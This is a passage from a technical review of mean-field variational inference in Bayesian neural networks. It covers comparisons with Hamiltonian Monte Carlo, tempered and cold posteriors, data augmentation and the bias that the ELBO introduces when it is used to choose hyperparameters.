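$$M_{ab} = \sum_{k,l} A_{ak} B_{kl} C_{lb}.$$

Every entry of $M$ depends on the same middle matrix $B$, so any two entries can be correlated even if all the entries of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent. If $A$ and $C$ are fixed and $B$ has independent Gaussian entries of unit variance, $M$ follows a matrix variate Gaussian, a distribution that other researchers use to model correlations within a layer. For nonlinear networks, Farquhar and colleagues prove that all the correlations can be non-zero, but only near a given input and for activations such as the leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero. They do not show that a deeper mean-field network can reproduce every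 full covariance matrix.

In one study's main measurement, researchers ran HMC on networks of various depths, all with about 1,000 parameters, trained to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points. They then fitted a diagonal and a full-covariance Gaussian to the samples around one peak. The diagonal Gaussian fit much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank rapidly as depth increased.

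This evidence is about the weights, and a small error in their distribution can still make the predictions badly wrong. In the ten-observation regression with 1,000 weights, a diagonal Gaussian can match the exact posterior variance of every weight. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to this Gaussian is only 0.74 nats, but its variance for $f$ is 11 times too large.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that, on the small Iris flower dataset, full covariance gave a lower test loss than mean-field with one hidden layer, but the two matched with two or more. For larger networks they used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training visits. Its diagonal and low-rank versions had about the same log-likelihood on the image dataset CIFAR-100 at every depth tested. In the results they collected for ImageNet, a larger image dataset, a mean-field network reached 67.4% accuracy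 and one with a matrix variate Gaussian reached 66.4%. These similar scores suggest that correlations between weights matter little for these tasks, but they do not show that either approximation is close to the exact posterior.

### What the ELBO selects

The universality theorems establish only that a good $q$ exists. As in very wide networks, its ELBO may be too low for training to select it. Foong and colleagues' construction has 252 weights and biases before the output layer if there are two inputs, 50 units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. Under a standard Gaussian prior, giving each of these parameters a standard deviation of 0.01 adds at least 1,030 nats to the KL term. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their theorem does not show that variational inference will find the good approximation.

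Foong and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 50 units on the same two clusters. At 300 points along the line through the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the corresponding Gaussian process by that of $q$. The mean-field networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not remove this pattern, which Odgers and colleagues later proved for linear regression.

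Foong and colleagues also tested whether the low uncertainty between clusters came from the objective or the starting point. They first fitted $q$ directly to reference predictions that were uncertain in the region between the clusters, then continued training on the ELBO, and the extra uncertainty disappeared. A good approximation was therefore available, but maximising the ELBO moved $q$ away from it.

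They also measured the effect on active learning, in which a model chooses its own training examples. The data came from a ship propulsion system, with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the error on held-out data, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

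| Model and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process limit, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process limit, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Choosing training examples by uncertainty instead of at random cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of about three. It raised the error of the mean-field network with one hidden layer sixfold, because the network kept choosing points far from the origin and never sampled many of the clusters near it. Adding layers reduced this harm, but even with four layers, choosing by mean-field uncertainty was hardly better than choosing at random. With randomly chosen examples, the mean-field network's error doubled between one layer and four, so depth made the basic fit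 worse.

Most of these tests use small datasets and low-dimensional inputs, where a reference for the exact posterior is available. They do not show how much the predictions of the approximation that maximises the ELBO differ from the exact posterior's predictions in a large image classifier.

### Comparisons with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running HMC on a 20-layer residual network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. Three chains produced 720 samples of the weights. On the test images, they measured how often a method chose the same class as HMC, and the total variation distance between the two sets of class probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute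 differences.

| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The mean-field network's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of a single ordinary network, but not as close as those of an ensemble of networks trained without any posterior. The mean-field network was also more confident than HMC on the test images. The linear theorem would suggest that it should be less confident on inputs like the training data, so the theorem's conclusion does not directly apply to deep classifiers.

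Predictions that differed more from HMC's were not always worse. HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy, while the mean-field network and the ensemble were the best calibrated. On test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the mean-field network was 75.4% accurate, compared with 70.9% for HMC.

The HMC reference also has errors. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard check for agreement between chains, but some weights clearly differed between chains. Such checks also cannot detect a region of the posterior that every chain missed. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats these runs as the gold standard and concludes that approximations that need less compute often differ substantially from them.

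A mean-field network can be too confident partly because different peaks of the posterior may represent different functions, unlike the peaks that arise from reordering hidden units. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, examined this in a model whose predictions they could calculate exactly. They replaced the continuous prior over the hidden-layer weights with 200,000 fixed random settings and kept a Gaussian prior on the output weights. The predictive distribution was then a weighted sum of Gaussians, one per setting, often with several separate peaks. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably for some network and dataset sizes. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, often only one did. More settings might fill the spaces between the peaks, but an approximation built around a single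 setting would still be too narrow.

In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) judged mean-field uncertainty more favourably. They fitted 500 noisy observations of a one-dimensional curve, using networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. HMC predicted the curve more accurately at every width, but its intervals were too narrow and contained the true curve less often than the mean-field ones. Wide mean-field networks with sigmoid units reverted to the prior, while those with ReLU units did not. When they instead increased the depth from one to six layers of 20 units, the mean-field ReLU network improved and HMC with ReLU got worse.

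These results do not show that the mean-field forecasts were closer to the exact ones. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their chains explored the posterior poorly, which would make the HMC intervals too narrow. Their prior also favoured a noise level far below the true one, so even the exact posterior may have been overconfident.

An exact Bayesian model gives the same predictions whether it receives the data all at once or in batches, with each posterior used as the next prior. Testing an approximation for this property requires no reference posterior. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) ran this test on synthetic regression and real image classification in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*. Variational inference failed to update consistently and forgot old data as new batches arrived, as did three other common approximations, including SWAG.

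With enough data, forecasts of new outputs may become accurate even if $q$ does not. *Variational predictive resampling* (2026) cites a recent proof that, under broad conditions, the total variation distance between the variational and exact predictive distributions goes to zero as the dataset grows. This does not guarantee an accurate variance for $f$. In the regression example, with 1,000 weights and a million observations at the same input, the exact variance of $f$ is 0.000001 and the mean-field variance is 0.001, about 1,000 times too large. Forecasts of a new output are still almost identical, because its noise variance of 1 is far larger than either value.

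## Training objectives that reweight the bound

A mean-field network that maximises the ELBO can stay close to the prior, and even one that learns can be too uncertain in regions with training data. Practitioners therefore often change the objective to give the data more weight. The most common change multiplies the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior by a factor below 1. Some practitioners start with a small factor and raise it, stop training early, or count altered copies of the training examples as extra data. Only some of the resulting objectives are still lower bounds on the log evidence.

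### The algebra of a weighted KL term

With a weight of $T$ on the KL term, training maximises

$$J_T(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + (1 - T)\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $p$ is the prior. The second form follows from adding and subtracting the KL term once. Since the KL divergence is never negative, a weight above 1 can only lower the value, so $J_T$ is still a lower bound on the log evidence, though a looser one than the ELBO. A weight below 1 raises the value. $J_T$ then exceeds the log evidence whenever $(1-T)\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is larger than the gap.

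$J_T$ exceeds the log evidence most easily when $q$ is close to the exact posterior. If $q$ is the exact posterior, the gap is zero, and any $T$ below 1 raises $J_T$ above the log evidence unless the posterior equals the prior. In the earlier model whose single weight has two possible values, the log evidence is −0.693, and $J_T$ is −0.597 when $q$ is the exact posterior and $T = 1/2$.

Taking $T$ out as a factor shows what training optimises instead:

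$$J_T(q) = T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the ELBO of a model with the same prior and with its likelihood raised to the power $1/T$. The identity behind the ordinary bound applies to it unchanged, which gives

$$J_T(q) = T \log Z_T - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_T), \qquad p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^{1/T}}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \int p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\,dw.$$

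Maximising $J_T$ therefore finds the member of the family closest to the tempered posterior $p_T$. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) give the same derivation in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* $J_T$ is at most $T \log Z_T$, which equals the log evidence at $T = 1$. This ceiling rises as $T$ falls, towards the log-likelihood of the best-fitting weights that the prior allows. In the two-value model, $Z_{1/2}$ is 0.34, the evidence for seeing the same observation twice, and the ceiling is −0.539. As $T$ goes to zero, the ceiling approaches $\log 0.8$, or −0.223.

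For any fixed $q$, lowering $T$ raises $J_T$ or leaves it unchanged. $T$ therefore cannot be learned by maximising $J_T$, because the result would always be zero, and values of $J_T$ at different temperatures are not comparable. Users have to choose $T$ another way, usually by performance on held-out data.

In regression, a Gaussian density with variance $v$, raised to the power $1/T$, is proportional to a Gaussian density with variance $Tv$. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior of a model with less noise when $T < 1$. Classification has no such equivalent, because the powered class probabilities generally don't sum to one. For example, if a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, squaring them ($T = 1/2$) gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.54.

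### Warm-up, early stopping and augmentation

| Change | What training maximises | Lower bound on the original log evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight above 1 | $T$ times the ELBO with a powered likelihood | Yes, looser than the ELBO |
| KL weight below 1 | $T$ times the ELBO with a powered likelihood | Not guaranteed |
| Warm-up that ends at weight 1 | The ELBO, once the warm-up is over | Yes |
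| Early stopping | The ELBO, but not to its maximum | Yes |
| Averaging over altered copies | A bound for a model that averages over copies | Only for that other model |
| Counting each example as $\rho$ examples | The same as a KL weight of $1/\rho$ | Not guaranteed |

A warm-up raises the KL weight during training. Once the weight reaches 1, the objective is the ordinary ELBO, and its value is a valid bound regardless of the earlier weights. The warm-up affects only which local optimum the optimiser reaches, but that effect can be large, as it was in Hinton and van Camp's experiment. If the weight stops at 0.1 instead, training ends with the reweighted objective rather than the ELBO.

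Early stopping keeps the unweighted ELBO as the objective but does not maximise it. The ELBO at the stopping point is still below the log evidence, and the gap includes whatever further training would have removed. Stopping early helps prediction in cases like Trippe and Turner's networks, which predicted best before the ELBO reached its maximum.

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its examples, such as shifted or mirrored images. Each training step usually draws one copy at random, so the objective in effect averages the label's log-likelihood over the possible copies. Wenzel and colleagues point out that, because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the logarithm of the label's average probability. With a KL weight of 1, the objective is therefore a lower bound on the log evidence of a model that averages its class probabilities over the copies, but not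 necessarily on the log evidence of the original model.

Some practitioners go further and count the copies as new data, multiplying the log-likelihood by a factor $\rho$. This gives a bound for an enlarged dataset in which each copy's label is a separate observation. Dividing the bound by $\rho$ to return to the original number of examples gives the KL term a weight of $1/\rho$. One of the variational papers that Wenzel and colleagues list used factors of 5 and 10 for this reason. The smallest KL weight in their list is 0.00001.

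### Recomputing the ELBO after training

The ordinary ELBO at $q$ is a lower bound on the log evidence, whatever objective produced $q$. To compute it, one averages the log-likelihood of the original training data over weights sampled from the trained $q$, then subtracts the full KL divergence to the prior. This takes only a few passes through the data. If training used no augmentation, one can instead subtract $(1-T)\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ from the final value of $J_T$.

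The correction can be large. In the earlier example of a hundred thousand weights, the KL term was about 193,000 nats. If such a network fits 50,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly and $T$ is 0.1, the training objective is about −19,300 nats, which looks far better than the −115,000 nats of uniform guessing. The ordinary ELBO is about −193,000 nats, which is worse than uniform guessing. The ELBO alone can't show whether the gap is large or the evidence really is that low.

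### Likelihood tempering and cold posteriors

A cold posterior raises the prior to the power $1/T$ along with the likelihood:

$$p_{\mathrm{cold}}(w) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

Wenzel and colleagues describe this as counting the data $1/T$ times while also sharpening the prior. As $T$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the weights with the highest posterior density. Writing out the KL divergence from $q$ to this distribution and multiplying by $-T$ gives, up to a constant, the objective

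$$C_T(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(w)] + T\,\mathrm{H}(q) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) - (1-T)\,\mathrm{H}(q),$$

where $\mathrm{H}(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)]$ is the entropy of $q$, which is larger for wider distributions.

The KL divergence to the prior penalizes $q$ for favouring weights that are improbable under the prior and rewards it for staying wide. Likelihood tempering weakens both the penalty and the reward. A cold posterior weakens only the reward, so the balance between the data and the prior over where $q$ should be centred stays the same. A cold posterior is therefore the more natural way to correct the width of $q$ when its centre is right.

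With a Gaussian prior, ordinary training code can produce either a cold posterior or one in which only the likelihood is tempered. Raising a Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives a Gaussian of variance $Ts^2$, so a cold posterior is the same as tempering the likelihood and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. Odgers and colleagues note that other priors generally have no such equivalence.

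### Two corrections for one regression

In the regression with ten observations and 1,000 weights, the best mean-field $q$ gives the fitted function $f$ the right mean, 0.909, but a variance of 0.990 instead of 0.091.

Likelihood tempering replaces the noise variance of 1 with $T$. The mean of $f$ under the best mean-field $q$ becomes $10/(10 + T)$, and its variance becomes $PT/(PT + 10)$, where $P$ is the number of weights. Reducing the variance to 0.091 requires $T = 1/1000$. The mean is then 0.9999, so the prior barely shrinks the fit towards zero. An intermediate temperature does not avoid this problem. At $T = 0.1$, the mean is already 0.990, but the variance is still 0.909.

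Odgers and colleagues prove that, for any linear regression with Gaussian prior and noise, the best mean-field $q$ for a cold posterior has the same mean at every temperature $T$ and variances proportional to $T$. The variance of $f$ is $T/1.01$, so $T = 0.0918$ gives the right mean and variance.

| Weight distribution | Mean of $f$ | Variance of $f$ | ELBO | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.909 | 0.091 | −15.34 | 0 |
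| Mean-field, maximum ELBO | 0.909 | 0.990 | −19.12 | 3.78 |
| Mean-field, tempered likelihood, $T = 0.001$ | 0.9999 | 0.091 | −759.05 | 743.70 |
| Mean-field, cold posterior, $T = 0.0918$ | 0.909 | 0.091 | −759.00 | 743.66 |
| Prior | 0 | 1 | −23.69 | 8.35 |

Both corrections leave the ELBO about 744 nats below the log evidence, and far below the ELBO of a $q$ that ignores the data. Nearly all of the 744 nats is the penalty calculated earlier for narrowing $q$ for every weight. The mean's shift under likelihood tempering accounts for 0.05 nats.

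The training objective can also be misleading. At the tempered solution, $J_T$ is −14.89, which is 0.45 nats above the log evidence, while the ELBO is −759.05.

Likelihood tempering gives the right variance here because two errors cancel. With $T = 0.001$, the exact tempered posterior would give $f$ a variance of 0.0001, roughly 900 times too small, and the mean-field approximation inflates this to 0.091. The error in the mean is about 0.3 posterior standard deviations. It lowers the expected log score of a new output at the training input by 0.004 nats, compared with a loss of 0.075 nats for the mean-field $q$ that maximises the ELBO. Tempering therefore improves the forecast a great deal in this example, but the shift of the mean would do more harm if the prior contributed more to the fit, for instance with fewer observations.

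Neither correction works at other inputs. For an input of the same length at a right angle to the training input, the exact variance of $f$ is 1. The ordinary mean-field $q$ gives 0.990, but both corrected versions give 0.091. With two weights instead of 1,000, matching the exact variance in the direction of the training input requires a cold posterior at $T = 0.55$, while matching it at a right angle to that input requires a warm one at $T = 6$.

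Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored forecasts on simulated test data, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. Along the data, a low temperature was best, and setting it too low did less harm than setting it too high. Across the data, the best temperature was above 1 with two weights and about 1 with 1,024. On their real regression datasets, the narrowing needed on familiar inputs corresponds to a temperature below 1, and the widening often needed outside the training range corresponds to one above 1. The corresponding temperature was lower on familiar inputs than outside the training range for all five measures of distance they used. A single temperature can therefore correct the forecasts on familiar inputs while making the network overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

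### Temperatures that fall with the width

In a network with a hidden layer, mean-field training can lose the mean as well as the variance, so tempering has two things to restore. Zhang and Randrianarisoa calculate how fast the temperature has to fall as the network widens. They use the linear network from before, with $H$ hidden units, and consider KL weights of the form

$$T = \frac{\tau}{H^c},$$

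with positive constants $\tau$ and $c$. The dataset stays fixed while $H$ grows.

The mean responds first. The earlier argument for why it disappears still applies, except that $T$ now multiplies the KL term. With $d$ inputs and the least-squares estimate $R$, the mean can leave zero only if

$$T < \frac{N\|R\|}{v\sqrt{dH}},$$

which requires $T$ to fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{H}$.

The variance responds later because nearly all of it comes from the many units whose weights have mean zero. In the equations for these weights' variances, the temperature appears only in the ratio $N/(vHT)$. If $T$ falls more slowly than $1/H$, this ratio goes to zero and the weights keep their prior variances.

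For ten observations at a single input of 1, with noise variance 1 and outputs averaging 1, the formulas give these limits as the width grows:

| KL weight $T$ | Limiting mean of $f$ | Limiting variance of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{H}$, or stays at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.909/\sqrt{H}$ | 0.909 | 1 |
| Falls faster than $1/\sqrt{H}$ but more slowly than $1/H$ | 1 | 1 |
| $1.30/H$ | 1 | 0.091 |
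| Falls faster than $1/H$ | 1 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, no tempering | 0.909 | 0.091 |

By the time the variance starts to fall, the mean has passed its correct value and reached the least-squares fit of 1, so no choice of $\tau$ and $c$ recovers both the correct mean and the correct variance. Linear regression shows the same trade-off, with the mean reaching the data average long before the variance is right. The weight that Huix and colleagues proposed, $\tau N/H$, is proportional to $1/H$, as is the weight implied by the data-emphasised ELBO of Harvey, Petrov and Hughes. In this network, weights of that order can restore at most the variance, not the mean.

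These results describe the infinite-width limit, and networks of ordinary width can behave differently. Zhang and Randrianarisoa solved the equations numerically for 40 observations and two inputs, at widths from 16 to about 268 million units. In theory, with $c = 0.95$, the variance returns to its prior value of 0.5 as width grows. In the numerical solutions, it first fell to 0.29 at about 1,000 units, close to the exact posterior's 0.25, and had risen only to 0.356 at the largest width. A user who checked only the variance at 1,000 units would think the schedule worked, but the mean was approaching 2.05, about twice the exact value of 1.03.

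Zhang and Randrianarisoa do not settle how a cold posterior behaves in the same network. Keeping the prior's pull on the means at full strength would not obviously help there, because that pull removes the mean.

### The cold posterior effect

One reason to lower the temperature is to correct for a crude approximation. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that the Bayesian posterior of a deep network may itself predict badly, which is a more troubling reason. They used Markov chain samplers that estimate gradients from minibatches, with no mean-field restriction. Their two main models were a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 images and a smaller network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

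At $T = 1$, the residual network's averaged predictions were correct on 88.2% of test images, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Cooling the posterior below $T = 0.1$ improved accuracy and log-likelihood, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

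If the prior and likelihood describe how the data arise and the inference is exact, a temperature of $T = 1$ gives the best predictions on average. Better predictions at lower temperatures therefore point to an error in the inference, the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues looked for errors in all three.

They first checked the sampler on small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself. Predictions from both their sampler and the more exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were best at $T = 1$. On the real tasks, changing the minibatch size did not remove the effect, and extrapolating to an infinite number of samples did not make $T = 1$ competitive. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough. However, the small networks had ten units per layer, so the results on them are weak evidence of the sampler's accuracy on a 20-layer network.

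The prior seemed a more likely cause of the cold posterior effect. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for the residual network from a standard Gaussian prior, a typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes. Larger networks also had lower optimal temperatures. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and they left its cause open.

### Augmentation, labels and priors

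When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without data augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. In their own long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They concluded that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox et al., 2022) explains how data augmentation could make it useful to raise the likelihood to a power above 1. If a label's log-likelihood is an average over $K$ altered copies of the input, the probability for each copy is raised to the power $1/K$. Each copy then counts as a fraction of an observation, and the posterior implies more uncertainty about the training labels than the modeller has. Raising the likelihood to a power above 1 reverses this.

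Even without augmentation, the standard likelihood implies less confidence in the labels than one might expect. If all sets of class probabilities for an image are equally plausible beforehand, then after one label the expected probability of that class is $2/(C+1)$ with $C$ classes, which is 18% for ten classes and 2% for a hundred. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ changes this probability to $(1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T)$, which is 92% for ten classes at $T = 0.01$. A network's prior is not uniform over class probabilities, so these numbers illustrate the direction of the effect rather than its size. Kapoor and colleagues used a likelihood that sets the level of label noise directly. With augmentation, it matched or beat the cold posterior while keeping $T = 1$.

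Aitchison attributes the cold posterior effect to how people build datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if $H$ people independently give it the same label. The probability that all of them choose class $y$ is then $p(y \mid x, w)^H$, which is a tempered likelihood with $T = 1/H$. In the earlier three-class example, two labellers agree with probability 0.54, and the missing 0.46 is the probability that the image is discarded. If this explanation is right, cooling should help less when labels are noisy, and Aitchison found that it does. Adlam and colleagues also found a cold posterior effect in regression, using exact inference in a Gaussian process with the wrong noise level. If the assumed noise variance is ten times too large, tempering the likelihood with $T = 0.1$ corrects it exactly.

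Data augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. The effect remained when Nabarro and colleagues used a valid likelihood that averages the network's outputs over the augmented copies. Wenzel and colleagues' film-review model also performed better at low temperatures, although by their account its likelihood was already clean, so that result needs another explanation. Izmailov and colleagues did not find the effect on film reviews, but they used a different sampler and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, and either difference might explain why.

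Removing augmentation also lowers accuracy. Without it, even Izmailov and colleagues' Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on CIFAR-10 reached only 89.6% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary network with augmentation. The two setups differ in other ways, including the number of training images, but a practitioner who wants the best accuracy will usually keep augmentation and so still has to choose a temperature.

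The evidence on priors is mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well and that heavier-tailed priors performed about the same as Gaussian ones. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed or correlated priors did not remove the cold posterior effect from convolutional networks trained with data augmentation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites evidence that priors fitted to data seem to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in larger ones. It treats the temperature as part of a bound on the error for new data, which gives no particular reason to expect the best predictions at $T = 1$. For Gaussian approximations with equal variance in all directions, this bound correlated with performance on new data.

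Wilson and Izmailov take a similar position from a Bayesian perspective. They argue that every realistic model is somewhat wrong and that tempering can partly compensate for many kinds of error, so it would be surprising if $T = 1$ were usually best. This is plausible, but if almost any error can make another temperature work better, observing that effect does not identify which error is present.

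### Approximation error and the latest tests

Odgers and colleagues add a cause that does not require misspecification. In their simulated regressions, the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no augmentation, yet cooling improves the forecasts because the mean-field $q$ is too uncertain where the data lie. This could explain why people who train variational networks keep finding that a KL weight below 1 helps. It cannot explain Wenzel and colleagues' original results, because their sampler does not force the weights to be independent.

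Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether the inference method matters more than the prior. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Without using data augmentation, they compared seven inference methods and four families of prior, from Gaussian to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy. They cooled the whole posterior, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001.

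The results depended heavily on the inference method and little on the prior family. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, the two mean-field methods, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect on all three datasets. A Laplace approximation with a diagonal curvature estimate was also sensitive to temperature, though its behaviour varied more between measures. The other four methods train a small set of networks together and push them apart, either in their weights or in their outputs. Those that separate the weights were nearly unaffected by temperature, and those that separate the outputs improved slightly when cooled. Even at their best temperatures, the two mean-field methods usually performed worst.

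This is the most direct evidence so far that approximation error contributes to the effect in variational networks. Augmentation was not a factor, and all the methods used the same carefully labelled images. If the labels or the prior were the main cause, cooling should have helped every method. However, a small set of networks represents the width of the posterior poorly, so a method that relies on one might be insensitive to temperature even if the exact posterior were too wide. There was no Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run to settle this.

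Cheng and colleagues also kept the scale of each prior fixed, so they tested its shape but not its width. They chose learning rates by validation accuracy, which may not suit measures of uncertainty. The mechanism behind the result remains unclear, because Izmailov and colleagues' mean-field network on CIFAR-10 was too confident relative to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, not too uncertain.

Lower temperatures have also helped outside supervised learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error and uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. The paper tested five temperatures on a set of small arcade games and found a clear trend toward better performance at lower temperatures. This is surprising because a colder posterior understates the uncertainty that guides exploration. The paper attributes part of this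 effect to misspecification.

It also cites a proof that, under several conditions, including a large sample, tempering does not affect predictive performance. The regression results with a million observations are consistent with this. The choice of temperature can still matter in reinforcement learning, where the agent starts with very little data, and in large networks, which can have far more weights than examples.

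## Choosing hyperparameters and models by the bound

Users often choose the prior variance, the noise variance and the number of hidden units by performance on held-out data, as they do the temperature. But these three are part of the model, and in principle users can choose them by the evidence, which requires only the training data. That would remove the need for a validation set and for a separate training run for each candidate value. The ELBO is used in place of the evidence because it is easier to compute, but the gap between the two changes with the hyperparameters, which biases the choice.

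### How the evidence penalises complexity

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, explain the penalty with a rough formula for a posterior with one peak at $\hat w$:

$$p(D) \approx p(D \mid \hat w) \times \frac{\text{width of the posterior}}{\text{width of the prior}}.$$

The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's, roughly the share of the prior's range that remains plausible given the data. A flexible model can fit the data better, but its Occam factor is small because the data rule out most of its prior's range.

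In the regression with ten observations, the prior variance $\sigma_f^2$ of the fitted function $f$ has been 1 until now. Here it varies, while the noise variance stays at 1. With $\sigma_f^2 = 0$ the model always predicts zero, and the log evidence is −18.69. The log evidence peaks at −15.34 when $\sigma_f^2$ is 0.9 and falls to −17.15 when $\sigma_f^2$ is 100. The best-fitting $f$ has the same log-likelihood, −13.69, for any positive $\sigma_f^2$. But when $\sigma_f^2$ is 100, the standard deviation of $f$ shrinks from 10 under the prior to about 0.32 under the posterior, and this contraction lowers the log evidence by 3.45 nats.

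The mean-field ELBO subtracts the gap as well. With $P$ weights and noise variance $v$, the gap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P \log\big(1 + \tfrac{10\rho}{P}\big) - \log(1 + 10\rho)\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{v}.$$

For two or more weights, the gap grows with $\rho$, so it acts as a second penalty on the signal. The table shows the result of maximising each objective over both variances.

| Objective | Signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ | Noise variance $v$ | Ratio $\rho$ | Fitted value of $f$ |
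|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evidence, any $P$ | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Mean-field ELBO, 2 weights | 0.483 | 1.083 | 0.446 | 0.817 |
| Mean-field ELBO, 10 weights | 0.263 | 1.216 | 0.216 | 0.684 |
| Mean-field ELBO, 1,000 weights | 0.229 | 1.254 | 0.183 | 0.646 |

Mean-field regression gives the correct posterior mean when the hyperparameters are fixed. When they are also chosen by maximizing the ELBO, the noise estimate includes part of the signal and the mean is shrunk too far towards zero.

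### Signal, noise and the shape of the covariance

Harvey and colleagues prove that the direction of this error depends on the covariance that $q$ may have. Their model is $y = \sigma_f X w$ plus noise of variance $v$, with a standard Gaussian prior on $w$. They alternate between updating $q$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, and updating the hyperparameters. Each update maximises the ELBO with everything else held fixed:

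$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_f}{v} L^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad L = I + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{v} X^\top X,$$

$$\sigma_f = \frac{y^\top X \mu}{\mu^\top X^\top X \mu + \mathrm{tr}(X^\top X S)}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\|y - \sigma_f X\mu\|^2 + \sigma_f^2\, \mathrm{tr}(X^\top X S)\Big).$$

Only the update for $S$ depends on the variational family. As before, an unrestricted covariance is set to $L^{-1}$, which closes the gap, and a diagonal one has diagonal entries $1/L_{jj}$.

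The variational family affects the hyperparameters only through $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X S)$, the variance of $Xw$ under $q$ summed over the training inputs. A larger trace lowers $\sigma_f$, because the trace is in the denominator, and raises $v$, because uncertainty about the function is included in the noise estimate. Using a family that overestimates this variance therefore leads to an underestimate of the signal-to-noise ratio, which Harvey and colleagues define as $\sigma_f^2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X)/(Nv)$.

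A diagonal $q$ overestimates it, as Odgers and colleagues also showed. Harvey and colleagues' proof compares two sums of the same function, $x/(1 + \rho x)$. For the diagonal $q$, $x$ runs over the diagonal entries of $X^\top X$, and for the exact posterior it runs over the eigenvalues. Both sets have the same total, but the diagonal entries are more evenly spread, which makes their sum larger because the function is concave. In the ten-observation example with 1,000 weights and $\rho = 1$, the diagonal entries are all 0.01 and the sum is 9.90. The eigenvalues are 10 and 999 zeros, and the sum is 0.91.

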